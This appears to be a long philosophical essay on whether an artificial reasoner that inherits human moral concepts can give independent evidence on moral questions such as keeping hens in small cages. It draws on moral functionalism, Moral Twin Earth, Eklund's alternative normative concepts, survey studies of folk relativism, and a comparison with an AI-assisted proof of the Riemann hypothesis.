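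The fixed points also affect how much humans need an outside check on their moral opinions. One reason for wanting a check was that evolution might have given humans the same opinions whether or not they were true. If any set of rules could have been the true morality, evolution would have needed remarkable luck to lead us to the right one. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer that the range of possible moralities is much narrower, because every morality for beings like us includes the fixed points. If they are right, people don't need a machine to confirm that humiliating others for fun is wrong.

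In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova asks what it takes to show that evolution has misled us about morality. We would have to believe that the adaptive moral beliefs differ from the true ones. For instance, having as many babies as possible might spread our genes, but we do not think it is a duty, and that is already a moral belief. Vavova argues that someone who could assume nothing about morality could not get evidence of being mistaken about it. Some inherited moral content may therefore be necessary for a person or a machine to find moral errors.

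### Most of ordinary morality

Frank Jackson's moral functionalism builds the most moral content into the concept. Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat* explains it through folk morality, a theory closely tied to people's moral opinions, practices and intuitions. People need not be able to state this theory, just as they can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Jackson's own version uses mature folk morality, which is what the theory would become after people had tidied it up and made it systematic.

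The theory defines moral words by a method that the philosopher David Lewis developed for scientific terms. Suppose, much too simply, that folk morality makes only two claims. Breaking a promise is usually wrong, and people who think an act wrong are usually reluctant to do it. Replace "wrong" with a variable:

There is a property x such that breaking a promise usually has x, and people who think an act has x are usually reluctant to do it.

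"Wrong" then refers to whatever property best fits this description, if it fits well enough. The full definition would replace all the moral words at once, leaving a long description of how several unnamed properties relate to one another and to non-moral things such as pain, belief and behaviour.

Because the best fit can be imperfect, folk morality can be partly false. Elliott and Isserow compare it with folk physics, which conflates weight and mass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that folk morality consists of 100 equally important claims, one of which is that keeping hens in small cages is permissible. One property that "wrong" might name makes 93 of the claims true, including the one about hens. Another makes 95 true but the one about hens false. "Wrong" names the second property because it fits better, so keeping hens in small cages is wrong, contrary to folk morality. An artificial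 reasoner could discover this before any human did.

Elliott and Isserow argue that a reasoner need not accept even the other 95 claims, because having a moral concept requires understanding the folk theory, not believing it or belonging to a community that does. Modern chemists similarly understand what "phlogiston" was supposed to be without believing that it exists. Elliott and Isserow are replying to Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who object to functionalism partly on the ground that people with a different folk morality would lack our moral concepts altogether. They answer that someone who understands how the theory connects its terms can also understand a version that connects them differently. Otherwise nobody could disagree with the morality of their own community.

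Functionalism builds more human morality into the meaning of "wrong" than the other theories do, but it does not require a reasoner to accept any of that morality, which is unexpected given the dilemma. Even the Surveyor, which began with no evaluative concepts, might be able to acquire "wrong" from the long description. It would then have to accept only that if anything is wrong, it is whatever best fits the role. It could even conclude that nothing fits the role well enough, and therefore that nothing is wrong.

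The drawback is that human practice helps determine what the word applies to. On Jackson's version, a verdict about the hens is partly a claim about what human morality would become once people had made it systematic. We can still learn something from such a claim, because nobody yet knows what that systematic morality would contain.

### What a verdict is worth

The general claim that human concepts bring human moral content is therefore too strong. On all five theories, a reasoner can have the concept it needs and still disagree with most humans about caged hens. The theories differ mainly over verdicts that hardly any human disputes.

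So the value of a reasoner's verdict depends on which question it answers. The table gives invented numbers for three questions, and the Pupil answers yes to each. In each case, the inquirer already knows what humans think.

| Question | Chance of "yes" if the true answer is yes | Chance of "yes" if the true answer is no | Likelihood ratio | Inquirer's confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
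| Is it wrong to humiliate people simply for pleasure? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99%, 99% |
| Is it cruel to keep hens in small cages? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 70%, 70% |
| Would it be wrong to breed hens that do not mind small cages? | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 50%, 73% |

The first row assumes that nobody would credit a reasoner with the concept of wrongness if it denied that humiliating people for fun is wrong. Agreement is then certain, as it was in the cases the interpreter needed to translate "glim", so it adds no evidence that such humiliation is wrong. If a reasoner could have the concept and still reject the verdict because of an argument, the ratio might rise slightly above 1.

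The second row is the Pupil's copied verdict on the cages, which also has a ratio of 1. Whether the verdict came from the concept or from the crowd makes no difference to its value as evidence.

Few people have considered the third question, so the Pupil has little to copy. Suppose it compares the proposal with cases it knows, such as drugging prisoners so that they no longer mind their cells, and considers which similarities matter. If this makes it more likely to say yes when yes is correct than when no is correct, its verdict is evidence. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, a "yes" raises the inquirer's confidence that yes is correct from 50% to about 73%, and a "no" lowers it to about 22%.

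The Pupil still relied on inherited content to reach that verdict, since it learned from humans that drugging the prisoners would be wrong. If humans are mistaken about the prisoners, the Pupil may be mistaken about the hens for the same reason. Such errors are part of the 0.3. If the Pupil avoided enough of them to reduce that figure to 0.15, a "yes" would raise the inquirer's confidence to about 84%. So inherited premises can make a verdict weaker evidence without making it worthless.

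The same reasoner can repeat what humans already think on one question and give useful independent evidence on another, so Premise 4 shouldn't treat independence as all or nothing. The reasoner can add most where the concept leaves the answer open and it has a reliable way to work the answer out, and it will usually add least where the concept nearly settles the answer or where it can copy an established opinion.

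### The comparison with mathematics

AI systems learned the word "prime" from humans, who use it for a whole number greater than one that is divisible only by itself and one. These systems have since produced new results about primes, so a reasoner can take a concept from humans without merely repeating what they already believe.

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis closely connected to how the primes are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it. In a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), Alpöge describes discovering the proof while "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Lean is a programming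 language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics.

Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis to make sure it said what mathematicians mean by it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. To check the proof itself, dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs verified the reasoning. The result was therefore intelligible, because it answered the question that humans had asked. It was also extremely strong evidence, because a false hypothesis would have had almost no chance of passing.

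People can understand this answer without understanding why it is correct. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, with no human-readable paper, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. People may come to understand such proofs with time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have already made sense of an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

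Most number theorists already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, but nobody would say the proof merely repeated their opinion. An expert guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, as Torres reports. This difference doesn't affect the evidence, because the programs that checked the proof would have given the same answer whoever had produced it.

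A defender of the dilemma now has to say what makes moral concepts different. One possible answer is that they can't be defined in the way "prime" can. Anyone who grasps the definition of "prime" can work out that 91 isn't prime, because it is 7 times 13, without asking what other people would call it. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "good" has no such definition, because whatever definition someone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that meet it are good.

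Sinclair describes another way a concept might work, in which people learn some typical cases and then apply the concept to whatever seems relevantly similar, with no precise rule for similarity. If "cruel" works like this, a reasoner has to judge whether a caged hen is relevantly similar to a starved prisoner, and it may have learned from humans which similarities count. Some philosophers go further and say that cruel acts share no pattern visible from outside the human evaluative outlook. Human opinion could then influence the Pupil's verdict even if the Pupil had inherited no belief about hens.

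This makes copying harder to avoid, but independence is still possible. People discovered a great deal about water before they could define it. If the definition of "cruel" also has to be discovered, a reasoner could find that our sense of similarity had misled us.

The lack of agreed premises seems more serious. Mathematicians mostly accept the axioms on which Lean proofs rest, so when a proof passes the checks, they accept its conclusion too. But suppose someone writes this moral argument in a language a computer can check: "It is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small gain. Keeping hens in small cages causes serious suffering for a small gain. Therefore, keeping hens in small cages is wrong." A computer could confirm that the conclusion follows, but this would persuade very few egg producers, who would dispute that the gain is small or that the first premise applies to hens.

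Most of the moral fixed points specify only that something counts for or against an act. To use them as axioms for ethics, a reasoner would also need to know how much each consideration weighs. People who accept every fixed point can still disagree about the weights, and a proof checker cannot determine who is right.

Moral concepts may also have a connection to motivation that mathematical ones lack. Someone can accept the Riemann hypothesis without being inclined to act on it. Many philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If they are right, a reasoner without anything like desires could not fully have the concept of wrongness, however good it was at proving theorems.

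Non-cognitivists give this connection a larger role. If a moral judgment is closer to a desire than to a belief, there may be no moral property for an independent witness to detect, and so nothing like a fact about primes for it to get right. But Sinclair points out that "true" can have a minimal sense, in which the thought that caging hens is cruel is true if and only if caging hens is cruel. A non-cognitivist can accept this without believing in moral properties, and can still be unsure whether the cages are cruel and wonder whether a reasoner is more likely to call things cruel when they are.

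## Thought experiments about communities with different moral words

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought that two people could mean the same thing by "good" even if they disagreed in almost every case about what was good. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagined a missionary with a grammar book who lands on an island of cannibals, whose most general word of praise also happens to be "good". The missionary uses the word for people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals use it for people who are bold and collect more scalps than average.

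In Hare's example, the missionary and the cannibals both use "good" to commend, but they commend different things. They still seem to disagree about what kind of person to admire. If "good" just meant "meek and gentle" to him and "rich in scalps" to them, each side could accept everything the other said. Real disagreement requires shared meaning, as David Merli explains in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, so Hare concluded that the meaning of "good" is not primarily descriptive and separated it from the criteria for applying the word. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* links this to his concern that people from different cultures and generations should be able to communicate about morality.

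If Hare was right, premise 3 is false of "good". An artificial reasoner could call small cages good, and mean by "good" what an animal-rights campaigner means, without having inherited any of the campaigner's standards.

Without the grammar book, the missionary would have to work out which island word expressed praise by watching whom the islanders imitated, rewarded and held up to their children as examples. He could do this without first agreeing with them about scalps, whereas an interpreter could translate "glim" as "cruel" only by finding agreement about cruelty. But a machine that imitates nobody and raises no children would give him much less evidence.

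### Clasping one's hands

Philippa Foot objected that people cannot call just anything good. In *Moral Arguments* (1958), she described C. L. Stevenson's version of the view she opposed, on which no rules determine which facts support which moral conclusions. On this view, people's beliefs are linked to their attitudes only causally, so a moral dispute can always break down even when both sides give reasons.

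In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Foot considered someone who calls clasping one's hands a good action. The speaker commends clasping just as the cannibals commend scalping, but the listener is baffled and has nothing to disagree with. The remark makes sense only with some special background, for example if clasping the hands prevents seizures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, she concluded that a judgment's content helps determine whether it is a moral judgment.

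*Is Moral a Dirty Word* describes a similar exchange. Hare had proposed that a man's moral principles are simply the universal principles he acts on. Foot replied that never treading on the lines between paving stones would not be a moral principle, even if someone always obeyed it and expected others to do the same. She suggested that a moral principle is marked by its seriousness and its concern with human good and harm.

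Foot's examples support only a weak form of premise 3. They suggest that moral concepts have a particular subject matter, which still leaves most verdicts open. The judgments of Hare's cannibals fall within that subject matter, since it is easy to see how a tribe at war might benefit from bold men. Foot's first mark also seems too narrow as stated. Someone who condemns cages because hens suffer in them is making a moral judgment, so the subject matter must include harm to animals. A reasoner could accept all this and still think that cheap eggs justify the harm.

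### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Most philosophers accept that "water" refers to XYZ there and to H2O here. If an Earthling insists that water is H2O and a visitor from Twin Earth denies it, they don't disagree, because they are using "water" for different liquids.

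In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story to test theories such as Richard Boyd's, on which "right" stands for whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. Suppose that on Earth this property is maximising happiness, the example in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011). On Moral Twin Earth the property is deontological, such as respecting people's rights whatever the results. The two words are otherwise as similar as possible. Both peoples use "right" to reason about well-being, normally act on their judgments about what is right, and usually let those judgments override other considerations.

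If Boyd's theory is correct, an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who argue about whether giving to charity is right mean different things by "right" and don't actually disagree, like the two people arguing about water. Horgan and Timmons think that they plainly do disagree, and therefore that their moral words have the same meaning. Surveys could test whether people outside philosophy share this reaction. *Good on Twin Earth* reports that Horgan and Timmons use the case to defend non-cognitivism, but it rejects their argument.

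Like Hare's story, Horgan and Timmons's case counts against premise 3, because the two peoples seem to share a concept while following different moral theories. But that impression depends on how much else they share. Elliott and Isserow imagine a people who call an action "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and "permissible" if it involves going to the gym. The actions these people call "obligatory" promote fat loss and build muscle. Hardly anyone would think they disagree with us about morality, since they seem to be talking about fitness. Horgan and Timmons's case therefore shows at most that people can share moral concepts when their moral theories differ moderately.

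Elliott and Isserow also reject the step from disagreement to shared meaning. As functionalists, they accept that the two peoples mean different things by "obligatory" because their moral theories differ, but they deny that this makes the dispute merely verbal. In their view, disagreement depends on people's attitudes and does not require that their words share a meaning or even that their statements conflict. For example, if one villager wants to spend the budget on a school and another on a road, they disagree even if each believes everything the other says.

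This may rescue functionalism, but it makes disagreement a poor test of whether a machine is answering the question we asked. A farmer and an artificial reasoner could be in real conflict over whether to open the cages even if they meant different things by "ought". The reasoner's statement about what ought to be done could then be true without being evidence that the farmer was wrong.

### An astronaut with a head injury

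Philosophers have also questioned whether ordinary speakers can reliably tell if people who speak different languages disagree. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids this problem by using stories with only one moral judge.

In Alien Nurse, you wake up in a hospital on another planet after a spaceship crash. The nurse knows you come from either C-Earth or D-Earth, which are nearly identical but have never had contact. On C-Earth, aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, and both philosophers and ordinary people have become consequentialists. On D-Earth, treating others as ends in themselves regulates moral concepts, and people are deontologists. The nurse asks whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. You are sure it is wrong. She then learns you come from C-Earth, so the crash must have scrambled your moral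 judgment. Should you conclude that pushing the man is right?

Sinhababu thinks that learning what regulates your community's use of "right" would not change your mind about pushing the man, although similar discoveries would change your mind about other things. If you had said that water is H2O, and then learned that XYZ regulated your community's use of "water", you would accept that water is XYZ. If you remembered your friend Ben as short, and then learned that a tall man had regulated your use of the name, you would accept that Ben is tall. Readers who would willingly push the man can imagine instead that they come from K-Earth, where "right" is regulated so that it applies to killing strangers.

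Another of Sinhababu's cases, Grim Arc, is set on a planet like ours. You come to fear that the egalitarian values of recent centuries were a brief aberration, and that race, class and gender have been the strongest influences on moral concepts across all of time. The causal theory implies that racism would be right if this were true, and Sinhababu takes this as a reason to reject the theory. He argues that the same problem affects any theory that gives the social environment a large part in determining what moral words mean.

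These cases limit what the Surveyor could tell us. With enough data, it might discover exactly which property has regulated people's use of "cruel" since the word entered the language. If Sinhababu is right, people could accept this discovery and still not know whether caging hens is cruel. A defender of the causal theory has to explain why people let such discoveries settle what counts as water but not what counts as wrong.

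### Correct heaps of pebbles

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, describes a species whose main passion is making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They cannot explain what makes a heap correct, but human readers soon notice that the correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. This reverses the usual set-up, because the outsider knows which heaps the word "correct" applies to but lacks the passion that goes with it.

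In the comments on the parable, one reader argued that a superintelligent AI would also notice the primes, and that any AI able to communicate with its makers would therefore end up with a similar morality. Another comment pointed out that the reader knew 8 pebbles was incorrect but was unlikely to devote a lifetime to sorting pebbles, an example of how a mind can understand what a community values without coming to value it.

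The pebble-sorters story offers some hope of resolving the dilemma, though most readers take it as a warning about AI. Suppose the pebble-sorters cannot agree about a heap of 1,957 pebbles. A human can tell them it is incorrect because 1,957 is 19 times 103. That verdict answers their question without relying on their opinions about that heap, and the human need not care about pebbles. If "cruel" also stands for a property that an outsider can identify, a machine without desires could give useful verdicts about cruelty.

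The pebble-sorters do not know the rule themselves, so they cannot easily tell whether a machine has found it. A machine might instead learn to reject any heap that can be divided into two or more equal heaps of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13 pebbles. It would agree with the true rule about every heap from 2 pebbles to 288, but it would wrongly call a heap of 1,957 correct, even though that heap divides into 19 equal heaps of 103.

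### A community that ought* to do otherwise

The machine in that example applies the wrong rule, and the pebble-sorters could in principle show that it is wrong. Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) describes a more troubling case, in which nobody has made a mistake. In a scenario called Alternative, a community speaks a language much like English. Their words "good", "right" and "ought" have the same normative role as ours, but are true of different things. Philosophers mark the foreign concepts with an asterisk, and so write that these people do what they ought* to do.

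Eklund calls two concepts conflicting alternatives if they have the same normative role but ascribe different properties. *How to choose normative concepts* (Lau 2022) gives an extreme example in which our word "right" stands for maximising utility and another community's word "right*" stands for minimising it, so when we ought to do something, they ought* not to do it. In Shamik Dasgupta's version, the foreign speakers are AI systems, which speak of "shmeasons" where humans speak of reasons.

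Horgan and Timmons ask whether their two peoples disagree, and use the answer to test a theory of meaning. Alternative stipulates that the two communities' words are true of different things, and the puzzle is what to make of that. Suppose you tell someone from the other community that what she did was not good. She agrees, and points out that it was good*. You say that there were strong reasons against it. She agrees again, but says there were stronger reasons* in favour. Every criticism you can make of her has an equally true counterpart that she can make of you. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, calls this an alarming symmetry.

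There are two main reasons to think such communities are possible. First, Eklund points out that on leading theories, what moral words are true of depends on more than their normative role. On Boyd's theory it depends on causes, and on Jackson's it depends on folk morality, both of which can vary while the role stays the same. Second, it is hard to see how a concept's role in motivating people could pick out one property in the world.

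### What could make one concept the right one

Alternative is compatible with moral realism as philosophers usually define it, since there could be mind-independent truths about both what we ought to do and what we ought* to do. Eklund calls this position mere realism. Many realists also believe that reality itself favours some ways of acting, so that someone who knowingly does terrible things has got something objectively wrong, even if he ought* to do them. Eklund calls them ardent realists.

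An ardent realist has to explain what privileges "ought" over "ought*". According to Eklund, the concept of privilege must be either normative or descriptive, and neither option works.

Suppose first that privilege is normative, for instance that the privileged concepts are the ones we ought to use. The other community can reply that its own concepts are privileged*, meaning that people ought* to use them. Both claims may be true, so the two communities are again in symmetrical positions.

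Suppose instead that privilege is some descriptive property D, such as being simple or widespread. People wondering whether to be guided by "ought" or "ought*" are not asking which of them is simple. If someone proposes a different property, D*, as the mark of privilege, the ardent realist cannot reply that we ought to care about D, because that reply uses the disputed word.

The question is therefore difficult even to ask. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, explain that if English speakers ask which actions are really right, the answer is trivially the ones their own word "right" applies to. The ardent realist believes there is a further question but cannot find words for it. Eklund considers it desperate to insist that privilege exists but that nobody can express what it is.

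### A true answer to another question

If a community like the one in Alternative is possible, the Deriver's "ought" may mean "ought*". The Deriver could then reason without error from the facts about hens to the true conclusion that people ought* to keep them in small cages. It would print "people ought to keep hens in small cages", and nothing in the sentence would show that "ought" stood for a different property.

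Even a moderate chance of this greatly weakens the Deriver's evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if it shares our concept, it is 90% likely to condemn the cages if people ought not to keep hens this way, and 10% likely to condemn them otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and its verdict would raise an inquirer's confidence from 50% to 90%. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that it is using "ought*", and that what people ought* to do about hens is unrelated to what they ought to do. In that case it is 50% likely to condemn the cages either way. The ratio becomes:

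(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74 / 0.26 ≈ 2.8

The inquirer's confidence now rises only to 74%. Making the Deriver more intelligent would help very little, because even if it never made a mistake about whichever property its word stood for, the ratio would still be only 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Eklund notes that the philosophical problem matters only if the two concepts conflict often and over important things. But even rare conflicts could matter to someone consulting a machine, because they may occur in exactly the cases people find hard, as with "glim".

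As with "glim", a verdict is still useful if humans know how the two concepts are related. McPherson discusses another of Eklund's communities, whose members introduce the word "thgir" for the property that our word "right" stands for but never use the word to guide their actions. We could learn what is right from their true statements about what is thgir if we knew that the two words stood for the same property.

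### Whether the role settles what the word is true of

The problem would disappear if any two concepts with the same normative role had to be true of the same things, a thesis Eklund calls referential normativity. As Schroeter and Schroeter explain, humans and intelligent spiders could then directly contradict each other about what is right, however different their moral codes, as long as each had a word with the relevant role. The thesis would also solve the problem for the Deriver.

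The word "and" illustrates how a word's role in reasoning could settle its meaning. We infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, and we infer each of P and Q from "P and Q". McPherson notes that many philosophers find it plausible that a word used this way can have only one meaning.

Schroeter and Schroeter argue that "right" is different. Their argument extends their earlier objection that Wedgwood's rule for "better" provides too little information to pick out a property. They point out that interpretations have to explain how people reason. When Theresa May concluded that she had failed because she had not delivered Brexit, her reasoning was valid only if "Brexit" meant the same thing throughout. An interpretation on which her word "Europe" stood for polynomial equations would be useless, because it would have no connection with how she applied the word. The normative role of "right" doesn't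 include which actions people call right, so it gives an interpreter no good reason to choose one property over another.

Some philosophers add that certain properties, called "reference magnets", are natural candidates for words to refer to. Lau replies that even proponents of this idea allow that several properties might be about equally good candidates for "ought".

Even if roles did determine reference, they could differ slightly between communities. Eklund calls this an embarrassment of riches. Lau illustrates it with a concept similar to blame but with a somewhat different pattern of behaviour and feeling. The problem seems especially relevant to machines. When people judge that they ought to have acted differently, they typically feel guilty. A reasoner that only changed its plans would have a concept with a different role, so referential normativity would not guarantee that its "ought"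 matched ours.

A realist could hope that only one of the competing roles is connected to any real normative property. Drake (2020), in a review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, finds little justification for this assumption and adds that the ardent realist also needs that role to be ours. Lau goes further and argues that our concepts would not be privileged even if no others were possible. If we discovered that a capricious god had made humans unable to use any others, this would give us no reason to think that reality favoured ours.

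### Authority without a theory of reference

McPherson agrees that referential normativity does not establish ardent realism. He imagines a connective that behaves like "and" until a certain date and like "or" afterwards. Its role might completely determine its meaning, but nobody would think that reality favours using it. He thinks the ardent realist should instead make a claim about properties.

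McPherson first separates authoritative norms from other norms. The rules of chess may require a move that etiquette forbids because it would humiliate the opponent. These norms can conflict without either being faulty, because neither has final authority over what to do. An authoritative property does have final authority, so it makes no sense to suppose that two such properties favour incompatible actions. Ardent realism is true if some ways of acting have positive authoritative properties and no negative ones, and no competing ways of acting have positive ones.

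Eklund's opponent could try to restore the symmetry by talking of authoritative* properties. McPherson replies that an authoritative property is by definition objectively special, so anyone who insists that another property is equally special is denying that authoritative properties exist. That denial is a familiar form of nihilism, which realists already had to answer.

This is a good reply to the claim that ardent realism makes no sense, but it would not establish which concept the Deriver has or that humans have the right one. If "ought*" stood for the authoritative property and "ought" did not, the machine's verdict would be an excellent guide to action even though it answered our question badly.

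Lau separates the theoretical question of which concepts are privileged from the practical question of which to adopt. Lau thinks the best answer to the theoretical question would be a definition of privilege like the definition of water as H2O, which is informative without changing the subject. Chemists could support their definition with experiments, but it is unclear what would support a definition of privilege. Even a successful definition might not settle the practical question. Lau finds no decisive argument against ardent realism but suspects that these problems together count against it.

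In the master's thesis *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, Spiller (2026) questions whether the foreign concepts really differ from ours. Spiller argues that Eklund's challenge depends on an unstated "Fragility Assumption" about how to tell normative concepts apart. Realists can reject this assumption, and then the supposed alternatives are not alternatives at all. For example, a realist might hold that two communities can share a concept even if they use it very differently. The other community would then have our concept but many false beliefs about what it applies to.

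If this is right, Eklund needs to defend the assumption. People would no longer have to worry that the Deriver's "ought" was a different concept, but they would instead have to ask whether the machine or the humans had false beliefs about what people ought to do.

### Why expressivism does not help

Eklund argues that expressivism offers no special way out of this problem. Expressivists hold that moral thoughts do not represent the world, and that moral sentences get their meaning from expressing those thoughts. If moral words do not primarily describe properties, it may seem not to matter that two communities could use them to describe different ones. Eklund replies that each expressivist proposal either leaves the two communities on a par or would work just as well for a realist.

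The expressivist Allan Gibbard describes a "last ought before action", the "ought" people use when they have all the facts and ask what to do. Perhaps nobody could think about what to do without such a concept. But as Eklund points out, it doesn't follow that everyone's last "ought" is true of the same actions.

Another proposal uses a minimal notion of truth, on which calling a sentence true expresses the same attitude as the sentence itself. An expressivist who approves of opening the cages can then affirm both that we ought to open them and that we ought* to, so the conflict seems to disappear. Eklund thinks this reflects only the speaker's approval, which is no evidence that reality favours opening the cages.

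Perhaps the role of "ought" is specific enough to determine what it is true of. The main example is Hare, who thought that the features of moral judgments led to a form of utilitarianism. A realist could make the same argument. But the more specific the role is, the easier it is to imagine a community whose concept has a slightly different role.

Camil Golub offers the most developed defence. He explains "ought" in terms of acceptable standards of practical reasoning. He argues that we can ignore a foreign concept unless it competes with ours, in which case we can use ordinary moral argument to show that our claims are true and the foreign ones are false. Eklund replies that "acceptable" could have an alternative too, and that Golub has to explain why our claims would be the true ones. Golub could appeal to the world or to the role of "ought", but a realist could do the same. If he says instead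 that moral inquiry itself makes our claims true, he has to explain why everyone who inquires properly would reach the same conclusions.

Eklund mentions a more modest use for expressivism. After learning both what we ought to do and what we ought* to do, we may still feel that a question remains. Some philosophers hold that the remaining question is what to do, and that people answer it by deciding, since no fact is left to discover. On this view, one machine could truthfully tell a farmer that she ought to open the cages, and another that she ought* to keep them shut. She would still have to choose which machine to follow, and more information from either one would not settle the choice.

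## What surveys and the world's languages show about shared moral concepts

Moral Twin Earth and similar stories rely on philosophers' sense of when two speakers disagree, which other people may not share. Since the early 2000s, researchers have put simpler cases to children, students and internet users. Linguists and anthropologists have looked for moral words and values common to all human societies. Both kinds of work bear on premise 3 because they help separate what is part of a moral concept from what people happen to believe.

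### Whether both judges can be right

Moral philosophers have usually assumed that ordinary people think a moral question has one correct answer. Early studies seemed to confirm this. In 2004 Shaun Nichols asked people about two men who disagreed over whether it was okay to hit someone just because you felt like it. About 78% said one man was right and the other wrong. Wainryb and colleagues put similar cases to children, and all the five- and seven-year-olds said only one side could be correct.

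Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011) that these answers depended on whom people imagined disagreeing. Most people know that January is a summer month in Australia. But if they hear that one person calls January a winter month and another denies it, they may picture two Americans and conclude that one of them is wrong.

To test this, they gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York two cases. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. The students were told that a classmate thought the act was wrong and a second judge thought it was permissible. Depending on the student, the second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their own college; a Mamilon, from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon; or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship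 or love whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

The pattern also appeared among 151 students in Singapore, and among 61 students in Charleston who saw all three judges side by side and so could easily have made their answers consistent. In another experiment, making Horace and Dylan's counterparts American or Algerian had no overall effect, so the students were responding to who judged the act rather than who committed it.

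They were not relativists about everything, either. When a Mamilon believed that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, or that pasta grows on trees, students at Duke University mostly agreed that someone had to be wrong, with an average rating of 5.5. The average was only 3.3 when the dispute was over robbing the Red Cross or breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital.

Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether the students meant only that the Mamilon had understandable reasons. They asked some students whether one of the beliefs must be incorrect, and others whether one of the judges must lack good reason for their belief. Students were more willing in the moral cases than in those about Napoleon or pasta to accept that both beliefs could be correct, but less willing to accept that both judges had good reasons.

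Of the three judges, the Pentar is the most like an artificial reasoner with goals of its own. Sarkissian and colleagues suggest that the students tolerated its judgment because people assess a moral judgment by the judge's own standards. But the students may instead have doubted that a creature devoted to pentagons had any word that meant "permissible". The questionnaire stipulated the translation, which an interpreter of "glim" would have to establish. On either explanation, a machine could deny that cages are cruel without contradicting a human who says they are, so its verdict would give the human little reason to reconsider.

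### Disagreement without a mistake

Horgan and Timmons argued that an Earthling and a Twin Earthling plainly disagree about what is right, and so must mean the same thing by "right". The argument assumes that if two people disagree, their claims conflict, so at least one claim is false.

Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018), tested whether ordinary speakers accept that link. They reused the stabbing case and the three kinds of judge with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. This time Jim overhears the other judge say that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and objects. Some participants rated whether at least one of the two judgments must be incorrect. Others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No". In a second experiment, with 521 people, this second group instead rated whether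 the two speakers disagreed.

| Statement rated from 1 to 7 | Same culture | Other culture | Extraterrestrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one must be wrong (Sarkissian and colleagues, New York) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| At least one must be incorrect (Khoo and Knobe, first experiment) | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Saying "No" was appropriate (first experiment) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| At least one must be incorrect (second experiment) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
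| The two speakers disagree (second experiment) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The ratings for error fell again in new samples, though by less than before, while the ratings for disagreement hardly changed. People saw a dispute with an extraterrestrial as a real disagreement but did not insist that anyone had made a mistake. When a third experiment replaced the stabbing with the claim about Napoleon's helicopter, the gap between the two ratings was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

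Khoo and Knobe explain the gap by treating an assertion as a proposal about what the people in a conversation should take for granted. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally answers "No, let's get a beer", they disagree although neither has said anything false. Two moral claims may similarly conflict as proposals even when both are true.

This only somewhat strengthens Elliott and Isserow's case against inferring shared meaning from disagreement, because each participant in these experiments answered just one of the two questions, so nobody gave both answers. The ratings for error in the extraterrestrial cases are also close to the scale's midpoint of 4 and vary widely between people, which is consistent with some people insisting that somebody is wrong and others denying it.

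The experiments also do not directly test Moral Twin Earth. Horgan and Timmons made their two peoples as alike as possible, whereas the Pentars care about almost nothing that humans care about. People might be more willing to judge that someone is mistaken in a dispute with a Twin Earthling than in one with a Pentar.

Surveys like those about Dylan can show how people use "wrong", but not which acts are wrong. Khoo and Knobe imagine a similar case, in which foreign researchers study the English word "here" by asking Americans whether two people in different places could both be correct about the speed of light "here". The answers might show how "here" works, even if the Americans knew no physics, but they would show nothing about the speed of light.

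Surveys may not show what "wrong" means. If people can misunderstand the word, as Burge's patient misunderstood "arthritis", then a majority who accept that a Pentar could be correct may be mistaken about their own concept.

### Cruel, but nothing against it

The judges in those surveys argued over the thin concepts "wrong" and "permissible". The question about the hens uses "cruel", and experiments have measured its negative evaluation, which might come with the concept itself.

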